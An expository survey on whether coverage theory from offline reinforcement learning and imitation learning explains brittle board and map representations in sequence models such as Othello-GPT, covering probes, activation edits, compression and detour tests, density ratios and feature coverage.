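# Whether coverage theory explains brittle world representations in sequence-prediction models

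## Sequence models that track a hidden board or position

A sequence-prediction model takes the beginning of a sequence and gives a probability to each item that might come next. Language models are the best-known examples. Most are transformers, neural networks that pass a series of tokens (words, parts of words or, in a game, moves) through a stack of layers. They are trained by next-token prediction, in which an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts the network to make that token more likely. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that we can infer little from this objective about how a network meets it. A network could meet it to some extent by learning which tokens tend to follow which, or by reconstructing the process that produced the sequence.

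Games and maps are useful for finding out which of these happened, because researchers know exactly how the sequences are generated. The board determines which chess moves are legal, and the street map determines which turns are possible. Transformers trained only on lists of moves or turns can learn to encode the board or a taxi's position, although neither appears in the data. Some of these networks fail as soon as a game or route becomes unusual.

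### A board that the model never sees

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move loses the turn.

The game starts with white discs on D5 and E4 and black discs on D4 and E5. Suppose Black opens on C5, White answers on C6 and Black plays D6. A model trained on move lists receives only the tokens C5, C6 and D6. During these moves, the disc on D5 turns black, then white, then black again. D5 never appears in a move list, because the four centre squares are full from the start, but the colour of its disc affects which moves are legal. White now has two legal moves, C4 and E6, but would have six if D5 were still white.

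The full sequence of moves so far is the history, and the board it produces is the state. Many histories can lead to the same state: D6, C6, C5 gives exactly the same board as C5, C6, D6. The part of a network's internal activity that encodes the state is its world representation. (In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, "world model" usually means something more, a component that predicts the effects of actions, as Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) note in *MetaOthello*.)

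The standard example is Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built for *Emergent World Representations*. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each playable square, and it had to learn even that C4 is next to B4. After training on 20 million randomly generated legal games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorisation cannot explain this accuracy, because a model retrained without any games that open on C5, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on those games. Those move sequences were new to the network, but some of the boards may not have been, since other openings can reach them.

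### Reading the state and changing it

Each layer of Othello-GPT turns the history into 512 numbers, called activations. Li and colleagues recorded these activations at many points in many games and trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict from them whether each square was empty, black or white. Their best probe, a two-layer neural network, got 1.7% of squares wrong on positions held out of its training. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network with random weights, which is a useful baseline because even random activations preserve some of the move list.

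*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that a probe this flexible might have computed the board itself when the model did not. This objection applies less to linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, but the first ones got more than 20% of squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that this was because the network encodes discs as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, rather than as black and white. With the labels changed to match, a linear probe got more than 99% of squares right.

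A probe's score should be judged against the accuracy achievable without the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated that knowing who placed each disc, without working out which discs flipped, gives 80% accuracy on the Othello board. The linear black-and-white probe scored 74%, so its score is not evidence that the network computes flips. The mine-and-yours probe's score of 99% is evidence that it does, since the baseline for that labelling is 81%.

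Even a perfect probe doesn't show whether the network uses the board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a hypothetical network whose activations have two parts, one containing the board and the other supplying everything the later layers use to compute the output. A probe would find the board, but the board would have no effect on the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports something close to this in a vision model that counts objects. A probe could read the count accurately from the final-layer activations, but replacing them no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, replacing activations did change the answer, though probes recovered little from them.

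So researchers also edit the activations. In the position after C5, C6, D6, for example, they can shift the activations until the probe classifies D5 as white, then let the remaining layers run. If those layers use the board, the network should give high probability to six moves instead of two. Li and colleagues made such edits, one square at a time, in 1,000 positions and compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both wrong and missing moves. The network averaged 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 boards, which no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

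Nanda and colleagues use a simpler method that works just as well. They replace the activations x with x + αp, where p is the linear probe's direction for a label such as "mine" and α scales the change. This left 0.10 errors per position. The result is also easier to interpret because the edit adds a single known vector.

A successful edit shows that the network uses its world representation, but not that it uses nothing else. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board, and in some late positions the complete board never appeared. Edits to the board still worked in this half of the game. Othello-GPT probably combines a board with shortcuts that don't need one, which would make it hard to sort networks into those that have a world representation and those that lack one.

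### Why legal moves are weak evidence

A model can produce legal moves nearly all the time without having the state nearly right. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) constructed a game to show why this is possible in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*.

Two players drop discs into seven columns, each of which holds up to n discs, and carry on until every column is full. A move is legal if its column still has room, so the state is just the number of discs in each column. Now take a model that ignores the history and gives every column a probability of one in seven, always. It has no information about the board. But it goes wrong only when at least one column is full. With n = 1,000, a column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs and is full in just one of those 1,001 cases. The share of states with no full column is therefore (1,000/1,001)⁷, or about 99.3%. In all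 of those, every move the model could make is legal. (This is a share of possible boards, not of the moves in a typical game, where the columns fill up towards the end.)

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model which allows exactly the legal next moves after every possible history has recovered the rules completely. But a model can be nearly perfect on next moves without having nearly recovered the rules, because two different boards can permit the same moves for a very long time. For example, one board might have 10 discs in its first column and another 20, with all other columns empty. Both allow any sequence of up to 980 moves. The shortest sequence that separates them is 981 discs in a row dropped into the first column, which is legal only on the board that starts with 10. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result in the theory of formal languages, guarantees that a separating sequence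 exists for any two states that really are different, but not that it is short.

### Three tests that look further ahead

Vafa and colleagues turned this into tests that need only the model's outputs and the true rules.

The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state, such as C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5, and checks that the model allows the same continuations after both. There are too many continuations to list, so the researchers sample 30 from the model after one history, using only moves to which it gives a probability above 1%. The pair fails if any of those moves does not also have a probability above 1% after the other history. The score depends heavily on the length of the continuations. One taxi-route model scored 100% when they were a single move long and 50% when they were longer.

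The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and uses the continuations that are legal after the first but illegal after the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also allows after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of all continuations the model treats this way that are in fact legal after the first and illegal after the second.

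Neither test is enough alone. The model that ignores the board in the tall-column game passes the compression test perfectly because it gives the same output after every history, but its recall on the distinction test is zero. A model that treated every history as a separate state could tell different states apart but fail the compression test, because it would also separate histories that lead to the same state.

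The detour test measures how well a model continues from positions it would not have chosen. As the model generates a game or route, the researchers replace each of its moves, with a fixed probability, by another legal one. The replacement is random or, in the adversarial version, the legal move the model ranked lowest. The score is the share of games or routes that stay valid to the end. In the taxi version, the researchers also check that the destination is still reachable after each replacement, so a model with the right map could always finish.

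A model can score well on the older measures and still do poorly on the newer ones. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) notes that an Othello model can make almost entirely legal moves, and have a board state that can be read from its internal representations, yet allow a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same position.

### Three ways to be brittle

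Here, a model is brittle if it is correct on ordinary inputs but wrong on legal, unusual ones. The definition covers only legal inputs because the rules still determine the right answer for them. For example, the streets of Manhattan stay the same when a driver takes a detour.

At least three different faults could produce the same illegal move. The network may not represent the state at all, and may rely instead on patterns that happen to hold in ordinary games. It may represent the state but update it wrongly. For example, after C5, C6, D6, a network that missed the last flip would still represent D5 as white, and might output D3 as a legal move. Or the network may represent the state correctly, but its later layers may fail to use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives an example of this last fault from outside games. On trials where a language model gave the wrong answer,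 a probe on its final layer could still pick out the right one 74% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate.

The compression, distinction and detour tests can't separate these faults because they measure only the model's outputs. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found pairs of taxi routes that failed the compression test even though a reading of the activations gave the correct final intersection for both. Separating the faults requires probing the activations at the moment of failure and then editing them. If the probe finds the wrong board and replacing it with the right one corrects the move, the fault was in the update. If the probe finds the right board, the fault lies in a later step. However, a probe is a trained model, and one trained on ordinary games may misread activations from strange ones.

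The model may be brittle because it saw too few unusual inputs in training. Coverage theory makes this idea precise by bounding the error on test inputs according to how much more common they are in testing than in training. If this fully explains the brittleness, failures should occur where the training data has gaps, and training on more varied games or routes should eliminate those failures.

Or perhaps training produced the wrong kind of representation, such as separate rules for familiar stretches of play when the task required a single board updated by every move. In that case, two networks trained on the same data could fail on different inputs, and we could not predict which inputs each would fail on by counting training examples.

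Both explanations can be true, since the training data help determine what a network learns to represent. When Beckmann and colleagues compared taxi models, the training routes appeared to matter more for the internal map than the architecture or the training objective. Both explanations allow for better data making a model less brittle, so showing that it does isn't enough to favor either one. The harder question is whether the distribution of training inputs alone predicts which inputs a model will fail on, and how badly, or whether one must also know what representation the network learned.

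## How coverage theory bounds error when the inputs change

Coverage theory's upper bound on test error depends on the model's error rate in training and on how often each input appears in training and in testing, but not on what the model represents internally.

The theory assumes covariate shift, which means that inputs may become more or less common but the correct answer for each one stays the same. Othello and street maps meet this condition because the rules and the streets don't change.

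### From training error to test error

Let P(x) be the probability of an input x in training and Q(x) its probability in testing. For a sequence model, x is a history. Let ℓ(x) be the model's loss on that input, a penalty that is never negative. In the simplest case the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, so the average loss is the error rate. Then

test error = Σ Q(x) ℓ(x),

where the sum runs over all inputs. As long as every test input also has some probability in training, we can multiply and divide each term by P(x):

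test error = Σ P(x) × [Q(x)/P(x)] × ℓ(x).

The fraction in the middle is the density ratio. The equation is still exact: test error is training error with each input's loss reweighted by how much more common that input has become. Now let C be the largest ratio. Because no loss is negative, putting C in place of every ratio can only raise the total, so

test error ≤ C × training error.

For example, if detours make up 2% of the training routes and 10% of the test routes, and nothing else changes, C is 5. A model with a training error of 0.1% then has a test error of at most 0.5%.

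A single unfamiliar input can ruin this bound. A history with zero probability in training lies outside the support, so its ratio is infinite and so is C, even if the history turns up only once in a billion tests. The version for partial coverage avoids this problem. Pick any number C as a threshold. Inputs whose ratio is at most C contribute no more than C times the training error, by the same argument as before. The model might get every other input wrong, but if the loss never exceeds 1, those inputs contribute no more than their share of the test distribution. Therefore

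test error ≤ C × training error + Q(ratio > C).

Suppose 2% of test inputs never occur in training, all the others have ratios of 5 or less, and the training error is 0.1%. With a threshold of 5, the test error is at most 5 × 0.1% + 2% = 2.5%. Any threshold gives a valid bound. Raising it increases the first term but can reduce the second, so the best threshold is the one that minimizes their sum.

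If every test input lies outside the support, the second term is 100% and the bound guarantees nothing. This was the case when the Othello-GPT model retrained without C5 openings was tested on games that began with C5, yet it made very few errors. An infinite ratio therefore doesn't imply that a model will fail.

"Training error" here means the error rate over the whole training distribution, which is not the same as the score on a finite list of examples. Sample size matters in getting from one to the other. Imagine M candidate models, at least one of them perfect, and a learner that picks any candidate with no mistakes on n independent training examples. A candidate with a true error rate of e gets all n right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−en). The chance that any candidate worse than e survives is therefore at most M × exp(−en). Setting this equal to a small failure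 probability δ and solving for e shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

training error ≤ ln(M/δ)/n, and so test error ≤ C × ln(M/δ)/n.

If ln(M/δ) is 100, then 100,000 examples guarantee a training error of at most 0.1%. With C = 50, they guarantee a test error of at most 5%, and lowering that bound to 0.1% would take 5 million examples. More data from the same source lowers the training error but does not change C, while more varied data can lower C.

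Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives a rough template for many results in reinforcement learning. In it, the required number of samples is a coverage factor times the complexity of the problem or model class times a power of the number of steps, all divided by the square of the permitted error.

### Two models with the same bound

Suppose one region of the input space contains 1% of training inputs and 50% of test inputs, with the mix of inputs unchanged both inside and outside the region. The density ratio is 50 inside the region and 0.50/0.99, or about 0.5, everywhere else, so C, the largest ratio, is 50.

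Model A errs on 10% of inputs in the region and on 0.1% of the others. Its training error is 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.1%, which is about 0.2%. Model B has the same training error, spread evenly over all inputs.

| | Error in the region | Error elsewhere | Training error | Bound on test error | Actual test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 0.1% | 0.2% | about 10% | about 5% |
| Model B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | about 10% | 0.2% |

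The bound is correct for both models, but it gives the same value for each. It can't be tightened, because a third model could make all its mistakes inside the region. That model would err on about 20% of inputs there and have a test error of about 10%, which equals the bound. A fourth could make all its mistakes outside the region and have a test error of about 0.1%, lower than its training error. The same coverage and training error are therefore compatible with test errors that differ by a factor of about 100.

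Finer measures of coverage don't distinguish the four models either. Averaging the squared ratios over the training distribution gives about 25 instead of 50, but this value also depends only on P and Q, which are the same for all four. To tell which model we have, we need to know where its mistakes fall, which we could learn by testing it on the region directly or from a theory of what it learned.

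The ratio also doesn't depend on how many training examples come from the region. It is 50 whether the training set has 100 inputs, with about one from the region, or a million, with about 10,000 from the region. In the second case, the model may well learn the region properly, and then both its training error and the bound will be low. But C alone doesn't distinguish a rare input from one that is nearly missing.

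### Coverage for a whole policy

In reinforcement learning, a program observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns only from a fixed dataset, which another policy may have produced. The relevant inputs here are state-action pairs.

Let μ(s, a) be the probability of the pair (s, a) in the data, and let dᵖ(s, a) be its probability when policy p is in control, combined over all time steps. The concentrability coefficient of the policy is

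Cᵖ = the largest value of dᵖ(s, a)/μ(s, a).

The coefficient can't be less than 1, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that when the policy is the best one, a coefficient near 1 means the dataset is close to expert data.

Earlier results needed a bound on this ratio for every possible policy. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, credit the original definition to Munos (2003). Their version requires that the ratio never exceed C, whichever policy is in control and however many steps it has taken. They then prove a guarantee for fitted Q-iteration, a standard algorithm that estimates the total future reward from each action in each state. In every round, the algorithm fits new estimates to the recorded reward plus its previous estimate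 for the best action in the next state. To come within a fraction ε of the maximum possible reward, it needs a number of samples on the order of

C × ln(|F|/δ) / [ε² (1 − γ)⁴].

Here |F| is the number of candidate functions for the estimates, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The requirement is proportional to C, as in the simple bound, and the number of states doesn't appear in it. The set of candidate functions must also have a property called completeness, which means that applying the exact version of an update to any function in the set gives another function in the set.

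The formula describes how the sample requirement grows, but it does not give actual sample sizes. With γ = 0.99, rewards matter for roughly 100 steps, and the last factor alone is 100 million.

Covering every policy is a demanding requirement. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives the example of a choice between a good action and a bad one, where the data mostly show the good one. If the good action makes up 99.9% of the data, the policy of always taking it has a coefficient of about 1.001, while always taking the bad action has a coefficient of 1,000. C for all policies is therefore 1,000, even though the data are nearly ideal.

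Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, require coverage only of the best policy, whose coefficient they write as C*. This is enough only if the algorithm is pessimistic about actions that are rare in the data. Suppose the best action always gives a reward of 0.5, while each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the data contain just one trial of a worse action, there is a one-in-four chance that its recorded average is 1, and an algorithm that picks the highest average will then pick the wrong action. The pessimistic algorithm subtracts a penalty from each average, using a larger penalty for actions with fewer trials.

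For problems with S states (at least two) and a single decision in each, they prove that the expected shortfall from the best policy is at most on the order of

√[S(C* − 1)/n] + S/n,

apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of samples. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. When C* = 1, the data come entirely from the best policy, the first term vanishes, and the problem becomes one of imitation. The S/n that remains comes from what they call missing mass, the states for which the data never happen to show the best action.

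A learner can lack examples of some states even when every state is in the support of the training distribution. If 1,000 rare states each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the learner trains on 100,000 samples, each state has about a 37% chance of never appearing. The learner would then have no example of about 370 of them.

Some algorithms need data that covers more than the best policy. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025) explain in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* that some methods for offline problems with safety limits have to evaluate the intermediate policies they produce. If the dataset doesn't cover those policies, the evaluations are unreliable, so these methods require strong coverage. The paper's own algorithm is designed to avoid these evaluations.

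A model that plays out a game or route is also following a policy, with the history as the state and the next move as the action. Using the history rather than the board as the state matters a great deal. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) defines coverability as the smallest C that any data distribution could achieve for a given problem. In a video game whose screen images come from a few hidden states, coverability depends on the number of hidden states, not the far larger number of images. This is because the hidden state determines how likely each image is, no matter who is playing, so the density ratio for an image is the same as for the state behind it.

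Move lists don't have this property. Two groups of players may reach the same Othello board equally often but through different histories. The training data could include every board at exactly the frequency found in testing, and the density ratio for histories could still be enormous. The compression test checks whether a model's errors depend only on the board, in which case the ratio for boards would be the one to use.

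### States the data never reach

Coverage is necessary, not just convenient for the proofs. Suppose the data never include a state s with two possible actions, and consider two worlds that differ only in which action is correct in s. Both worlds produce the same data, so any learner behaves the same way in both. In at least one world, it will therefore choose the wrong action in s at least half the time. If testing reaches s with probability q, the error in that world is at least q/2, and collecting more data from the same distribution won't lower that bound.

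Chen and Jiang regard this kind of example as trivial, since it depends on a bad choice of data. They prove that, in general, a learner can't avoid the problem even with the best possible data. Their example is a tree with H steps, in which every state offers A actions and each action leads to a new state. Every path ends in a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except for one path where the probability is slightly higher, at 1/2 + ε. Finding this path takes on the order of Aᴴ/ε² samples.

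With two actions and 20 steps, there are 1,048,576 paths, each with its own endpoint. For any given endpoint, some policy reaches it with certainty, but no dataset can give every endpoint more than a 1 in 1,048,576 share. C is therefore at least 1,048,576 for every possible dataset. This bound increases with more actions and grows exponentially with more steps, so the environment itself can make coverage unattainable.

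Both arguments rely on problems where one state provides no information about another. Finding an ordinary endpoint in the tree doesn't help a learner find the good one, except by elimination. Othello is different because the rule for flipping discs is the same all over the board. Steier's survey allows for such cases when it says that consistent improvement is impossible "without further assumptions" if the coefficient is infinite. A model that had learned the flipping rule could be right about boards it had never seen, but the density ratio would not reflect this.

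### When a model's mistakes change its inputs

In the basic bound, the test distribution is fixed in advance. But when a model generates a whole route, each turn it chooses becomes part of the input for the next, so the test distribution depends on the model's own mistakes.

Imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations (of driving, for example), has the same difficulty. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that errors can compound, so the bound on the total error grows with the square of the number of steps in the task.

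The partial-coverage argument explains why the error bound grows with the square of the horizon T. Let ε be the learner's average error rate per step in the states the expert visits, and suppose for simplicity that the expert always chooses the same action in the same state. The learner reaches any given state without a prior mistake no more often than the expert reaches that state, so the density ratio for these visits is at most 1. The chance that the learner has made a mistake by the end of any given step is at most the sum of the error rates up to then, which can't exceed Tε. In the worst case, it gets everything wrong from its first mistake on. The probability of an error at each step is then at most Tε, so the expected number of errors over all T steps is at most T²ε.

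Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that errors can grow this fast and cite a formula by Kääriäinen (2006) for a sequence-prediction problem. The formula applies to a string of bits in which each bit depends on the one before, so one mistake flips all later answers until a second mistake flips them back. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the expected number of wrong bits is about 0.05 over 10 steps and 4.7 over 100 steps, or about 87 times as many errors for a sequence ten times as long. If mistakes did not affect later inputs, the expected number over 100 steps would be 0.1.

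Some tasks allow recovery from a mistake. A driver who misses a turn can often take the next one and be back on route within a few blocks. But demonstrations by a competent expert may contain no missed turns, so a learner trained on them would have no examples of how to recover.

Ross and colleagues' solution is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. The learner then acts for itself, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these labelled states to the original dataset, trains a new policy on all the data, and repeats the process. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the training distribution gradually adapts to the one that the learner's own behaviour creates.

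This replaces the T²ε bound with uTε′ plus a constant, where ε′ is the error of the best single policy on the states collected over all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover in a few steps, u is a small constant and the total cost grows only in proportion to T. But u may be as large as T if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, and the bound is then quadratic in T again. ε′ may also be larger than ε, because it measures how well one policy can do on the learner's states as well as the expert's.

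In tests by Ross and colleagues, DAgger outperformed earlier methods on steering in a 3D racing game and on *Super Mario Bros.* But it needs an expert that can respond in any state the learner reaches. A program that knows the rules of Othello could do this for any legal history, but an archive of tournament games could not.

### What log loss changes

The T²ε bound starts from a per-step error rate, but sequence models learn from complete sequences, which supports a stronger argument. Their training minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The log losses for a sequence add up to the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so minimising the total means choosing the model that makes the complete training sequences most probable.

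The simplest case again has M candidate policies, including the expert's. Each policy always chooses the same action in a given state, so it gives that action probability 1 and every other action probability 0. A single disagreement with a demonstration therefore makes a policy's log loss infinite, so the learner must pick a policy that matches every action in all n demonstrations.

Let r be the share of the expert's complete sequences on which the learner would disagree with the expert at least once. The earlier elimination argument, applied to sequences instead of single inputs, gives r ≤ ln(M/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ, and this bound doesn't depend on the horizon T. The learner copies the whole sequence without a mistake with probability 1 − r, and otherwise makes at most T mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most T × ln(M/δ)/n, which is proportional to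 T and requires no corrections from the expert.

If ln(M/δ) = 100, n = 100,000 and T = 100, at most 0.1% of sequences contain a disagreement, so the expected number of mistakes is at most 0.1. Knowing only that the error rate per step is at most 0.1% would guarantee only that this number is at most 10.

This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell. Their theorem covers any policy with a given error rate per step, including one whose rare mistakes are scattered over many sequences. The log-loss argument shows that training on enough complete sequences rules out such policies, at least when one of the candidates is correct. The bound also depends on the number of candidates, M, so if each step had its own set of rules to learn, ln M would grow with T and the bound would again be quadratic. A transformer applies the same weights at every step, so this is less of a concern. For models that output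 probabilities between 0 and 1, a similar argument bounds the difference between the model's distribution over complete sequences and the expert's.

Predicting one token at a time therefore does not inevitably cause errors to compound. But the log-loss guarantee applies to a model that continues its own sequences without intervention. In the detour test, the researchers replace moves, which may produce histories that are rare or absent in training even if the model has made no mistakes. The guarantee does not limit this change in the model's inputs.

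### Coverage of good responses

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use "coverage" in a different sense. For them, coverage means that the model gives good responses enough probability for repeated sampling to find one. They study how next-token prediction on a large body of text, the first stage of training a language model, prepares the model for later stages that reward good answers.

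Take a prompt x and a response y. Let D(y|x) be the probability of the response in the training data and m(y|x) its probability in the model's output. The coverage profile at N is the probability that a response drawn from the data has

D(y|x)/m(y|x) ≥ N.

A low coverage profile is good because it means that few responses in the data are much rarer in the model. N corresponds to the number of attempts in Best-of-N sampling, where the model produces N responses and a scoring rule keeps the best. If the only correct response has a 0.1% probability under the model, the chance of finding it is about 1% in 10 attempts and 63% in 1,000. Chen and colleagues prove that Best-of-N works when the model's coverage profile is good and fails when it isn't.

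They also show why average log loss can be a poor guide to this kind of success. A response with a probability of 0.01% in the data will be absent from a set of 1,000 training examples about 90% of the time. When it is absent, a model that matches the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero. The model's expected log loss is then infinite, even though its output is missing at most 0.01% of the data's responses.

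In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the model's excess log loss over a perfect model grew in proportion to sequence length, but its coverage profile did not. Chen and colleagues prove a matching result for a simplified class of sequence models with a small, fixed number of parameters. For these models, the coverage profile falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of training sequences, and depends little on sequence length.

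A model with a good coverage profile can still give many wrong answers. For example, a model might sample from the data distribution half the time and produce nonsense the other half. Every response in the data is then at most twice as probable under the data distribution as under the model, so the coverage profile is zero for any N above 2. Sampling a few times and keeping the best response would work well for this model. A detour test allows only one attempt, and a single illegal move invalidates the route.

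The theorem also assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as training prompts. It concerns the responses a model can produce to familiar prompts, whereas a detour changes the prompt.

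## What the bounds assume and where they say nothing

For a sequence model, we can take density ratios over histories, over states, or over features of either. The ratio may be small under one choice and infinite under another.

### Counting states or counting histories

Suppose a taxi model's training routes all reach an intersection by going 10 blocks east and then 10 blocks north. The test routes reach it just as often, but by alternating between east and north. The density ratio is 1 for the taxi's position at that intersection but infinite for the test histories, because no training route contains them. From the same starting point, 184,756 different 20-block routes lead to this intersection, and the legal turns are the same after all of them.

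*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives an even simpler example, with one state and two actions that both lead back to it. The data come from a policy that picks actions at random, and we want to evaluate a policy that always picks the first. The ratio for the state paired with the first action is 2, however long the policy runs. The ratio for the history doubles with every step, so after 30 steps it is more than a billion. Yet a fairly small dataset is enough to learn what both actions do.

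The same thing happens whenever a program can't observe the state and uses the whole history instead. *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions* (Zhang and Jiang, 2024) points out that the density ratio for a history is then the product of the ratios for its individual actions. The environment's probabilities cancel because it responds to the same actions in the same way under both policies. If the test policy is 10% more likely than the training policy to choose each move of a 60-move game, the ratio for the complete game is 1.1⁶⁰, or about 300.

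The ratio for states gives a valid bound if the model's loss depends only on the state. We can then sum the probabilities of all histories that lead to each state and apply the density-ratio bound to the totals. A taxi model that maps both kinds of route to the same position could therefore choose its next turn correctly without training on alternating routes. Good coverage over states wouldn't help a model that had learned to turn after the tenth block north. But the model has to learn to map different histories to one state, and good coverage over states can't explain how it learns this.

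Data can include many visits to every state and still leave out crucial information. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) proves this with a grid of two lanes that look identical. At each step, an agent can continue in its lane or pass through a gate that puts it in the upper or lower lane. The only unknown is which lane the agent enters if it continues at the first step. A reward at the end is more likely in one lane than the other, and the task is to estimate the expected reward of always continuing.

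From the second step on, the policy that recorded the data is in each lane at least a third of the time. But once it has used a gate, its lane no longer depends on the unknown first move, so only runs in which it never uses a gate are informative. These make up about 15% of 4-step runs and 1 in 22,000 of 24-step runs. To be right 90% of the time, the best possible estimator needs 43 4-step runs or 143,982 24-step runs.

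Zhang and Jiang found conditions that avoid exponential growth in some problems with hidden states. These include belief coverage, which requires the recorded histories to support sufficiently varied beliefs about the hidden state, and outcome coverage, which concerns what happens from the current step onward. *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* (2025) extends such guarantees to target policies that depend on the history. Jajoo's grid meets versions of both conditions, but its recording policy also depends on the history, because it tends to repeat its last choice of gate. Jajoo presents the grid as a worst case, not a typical navigation task.

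### Coverage of features

Density ratios treat every input as unrelated to every other, but most models can't make arbitrary errors on each input separately. Suppose a model describes an input x by a list of numbers φ(x), called features, and outputs a weighted sum of them. If the correct answer is also a weighted sum of these features, the model's error on x is u·φ(x), where u is the difference between the model's weights and the correct ones. The feature coefficient is the largest value, over all possible u, of

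average of (u·φ(x))² in testing / average of (u·φ(x))² in training.

The squared error in testing is then at most this coefficient times the squared error in training. Jiang and Xie note that the coefficient can be finite even when the density ratio is infinite, because the training data only need to cover the directions in feature space found in the test data.

For example, let the inputs be pairs of numbers and the features be the two numbers themselves. Training uses (1,0) and (0,1) equally often, and testing uses only (1,1). The density ratio is infinite because (1,1) never occurs in training. But if the two weights are off by u₁ and u₂, the squared error is (u₁² + u₂²)/2 in training and (u₁ + u₂)² in testing, so the testing error is at most 4 times the training error. It reaches that maximum when u₁ = u₂. If the correct weights are 3 and 5 and the model has learned 3.1 and 5.1, its squared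 error is 0.01 in training and 0.04 in testing.

If we add the product of the two numbers as a third feature, that feature is 0 on both training inputs and 1 on the test input, so the training data contain no information about its weight. A model that outputs 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 7x₁x₂ makes no errors in training but gives 15 instead of 8 on (1,1). The inputs and correct answers are the same as before, but the feature coefficient is now infinite because the set of functions the model might have learned is larger.

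A finite coefficient can still be large. With n numbers instead of two, training on inputs that contain a single 1 and testing on the input of all 1s gives a coefficient of n², or 100 for n = 10.

This measure includes the earlier ones as special cases. If every history has its own feature, the feature coefficient equals the largest density ratio over histories. If all histories that lead to the same state share a feature, it equals the largest ratio over states. Other features fall between these two cases or go beyond them. A model that represented a board square by square could treat a chess position absent from training as a new arrangement of familiar parts, and a model of composed functions might do the same with a new combination. Whether coverage is good therefore depends on the model's features.

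The basic theory assumes those features are specified in advance, but a transformer learns them from the training data, so we can't calculate the coefficient from the data alone. Some theorems cover learned features. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) gives a guarantee for environments whose next-state probabilities are products of two sets of unknown features. The guarantee measures coverage with the true features and assumes they are among the learner's candidates. *Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2021) uses a similar coefficient, which is never larger than the density ratio and can be much smaller.

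These results remove the need to know the features in advance, but they apply only to specific algorithms and kinds of environment. Nobody has shown that a transformer trained on move lists learns the features that would make coverage good, and whether it does is a question about its world representation.

### Merging states that only look alike

Histories that lead to the same state can safely share a feature because they have the same future. When different states share a feature, the learner may need far more data. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) quantify this increase in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* for offline policy evaluation, which estimates from recorded data how much reward a policy would collect.

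The learner has a set of candidate value functions, each of which assigns an expected future reward to every state and action. One of them is correct, and the policy's concentrability coefficient is finite. Chen and Jiang's guarantee for fitted Q-iteration also needs completeness. An earlier proof showed that this requirement can't be dropped in general, but it relied on unnatural datasets, such as ones that hide everything after the first two steps.

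Jia and colleagues prove that the same is true when the data consist of complete runs of a single policy. Their hard problems have only two actions and two candidate functions. For a task of H steps, the coefficient grows no faster than H³, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with H.

The difficulty comes from states that no candidate function distinguishes. When there are very many states, most appear in the data at most once, so the learner has no other way to tell them apart and can do no better than merge them into groups. In the merged process, each group's transitions are the average of its members' transitions, weighted by how often each member appears in the data. The number of samples required depends on the coefficient of this merged process.

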